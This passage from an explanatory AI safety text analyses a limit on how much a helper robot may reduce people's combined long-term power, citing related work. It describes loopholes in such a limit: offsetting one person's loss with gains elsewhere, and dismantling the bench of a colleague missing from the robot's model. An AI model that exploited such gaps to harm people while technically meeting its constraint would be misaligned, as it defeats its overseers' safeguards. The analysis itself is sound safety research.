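$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big] \le \frac{2^{-P(s)}}{1-\gamma}$$

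The right-hand side is what the score would be if everyone's combined power stayed as it is now. (The inequality in the paper has minus signs on both sides, which reverse its direction.) The posterior doesn't appear in the inequality. A robot that favours A by 65,536 to 1 can carry the colleague's tools to bench A, which is a harmless mistake if she wanted B. But if the benches are her only options, the robot can't permanently dismantle B unless the loss is made up elsewhere.

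This design fits the problem better than the others here because inferences about goals affect only how the agent helps and can't be used to excuse harm. But nobody has tested it, and it has the same weaknesses as the score. The limit applies to everyone's combined power, so two stools or a gain for ten other people could still offset the loss of the bench. A separate limit for each person would partly fix this, but it would also rule out many ordinary actions that leave someone with slightly fewer options.

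A limit of this kind may also be impossible to meet. People often lose options through no action of the robot's, for example when a shop closes for the night, and Heitzig and Potham note that forbidding any fall in long-term power might leave the robot with no permitted action. Krakovna and colleagues compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start, which would avoid holding the robot responsible for the shop closing.

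The robot also has to know which people to count. Yang and colleagues point out that counting a bystander's empowerment requires knowing what actions that person can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. The sum in $P(s)$ includes only the people in the robot's model. If a colleague is out of the room and the designer didn't think to include her, the robot can take her bench apart without breaking the limit.
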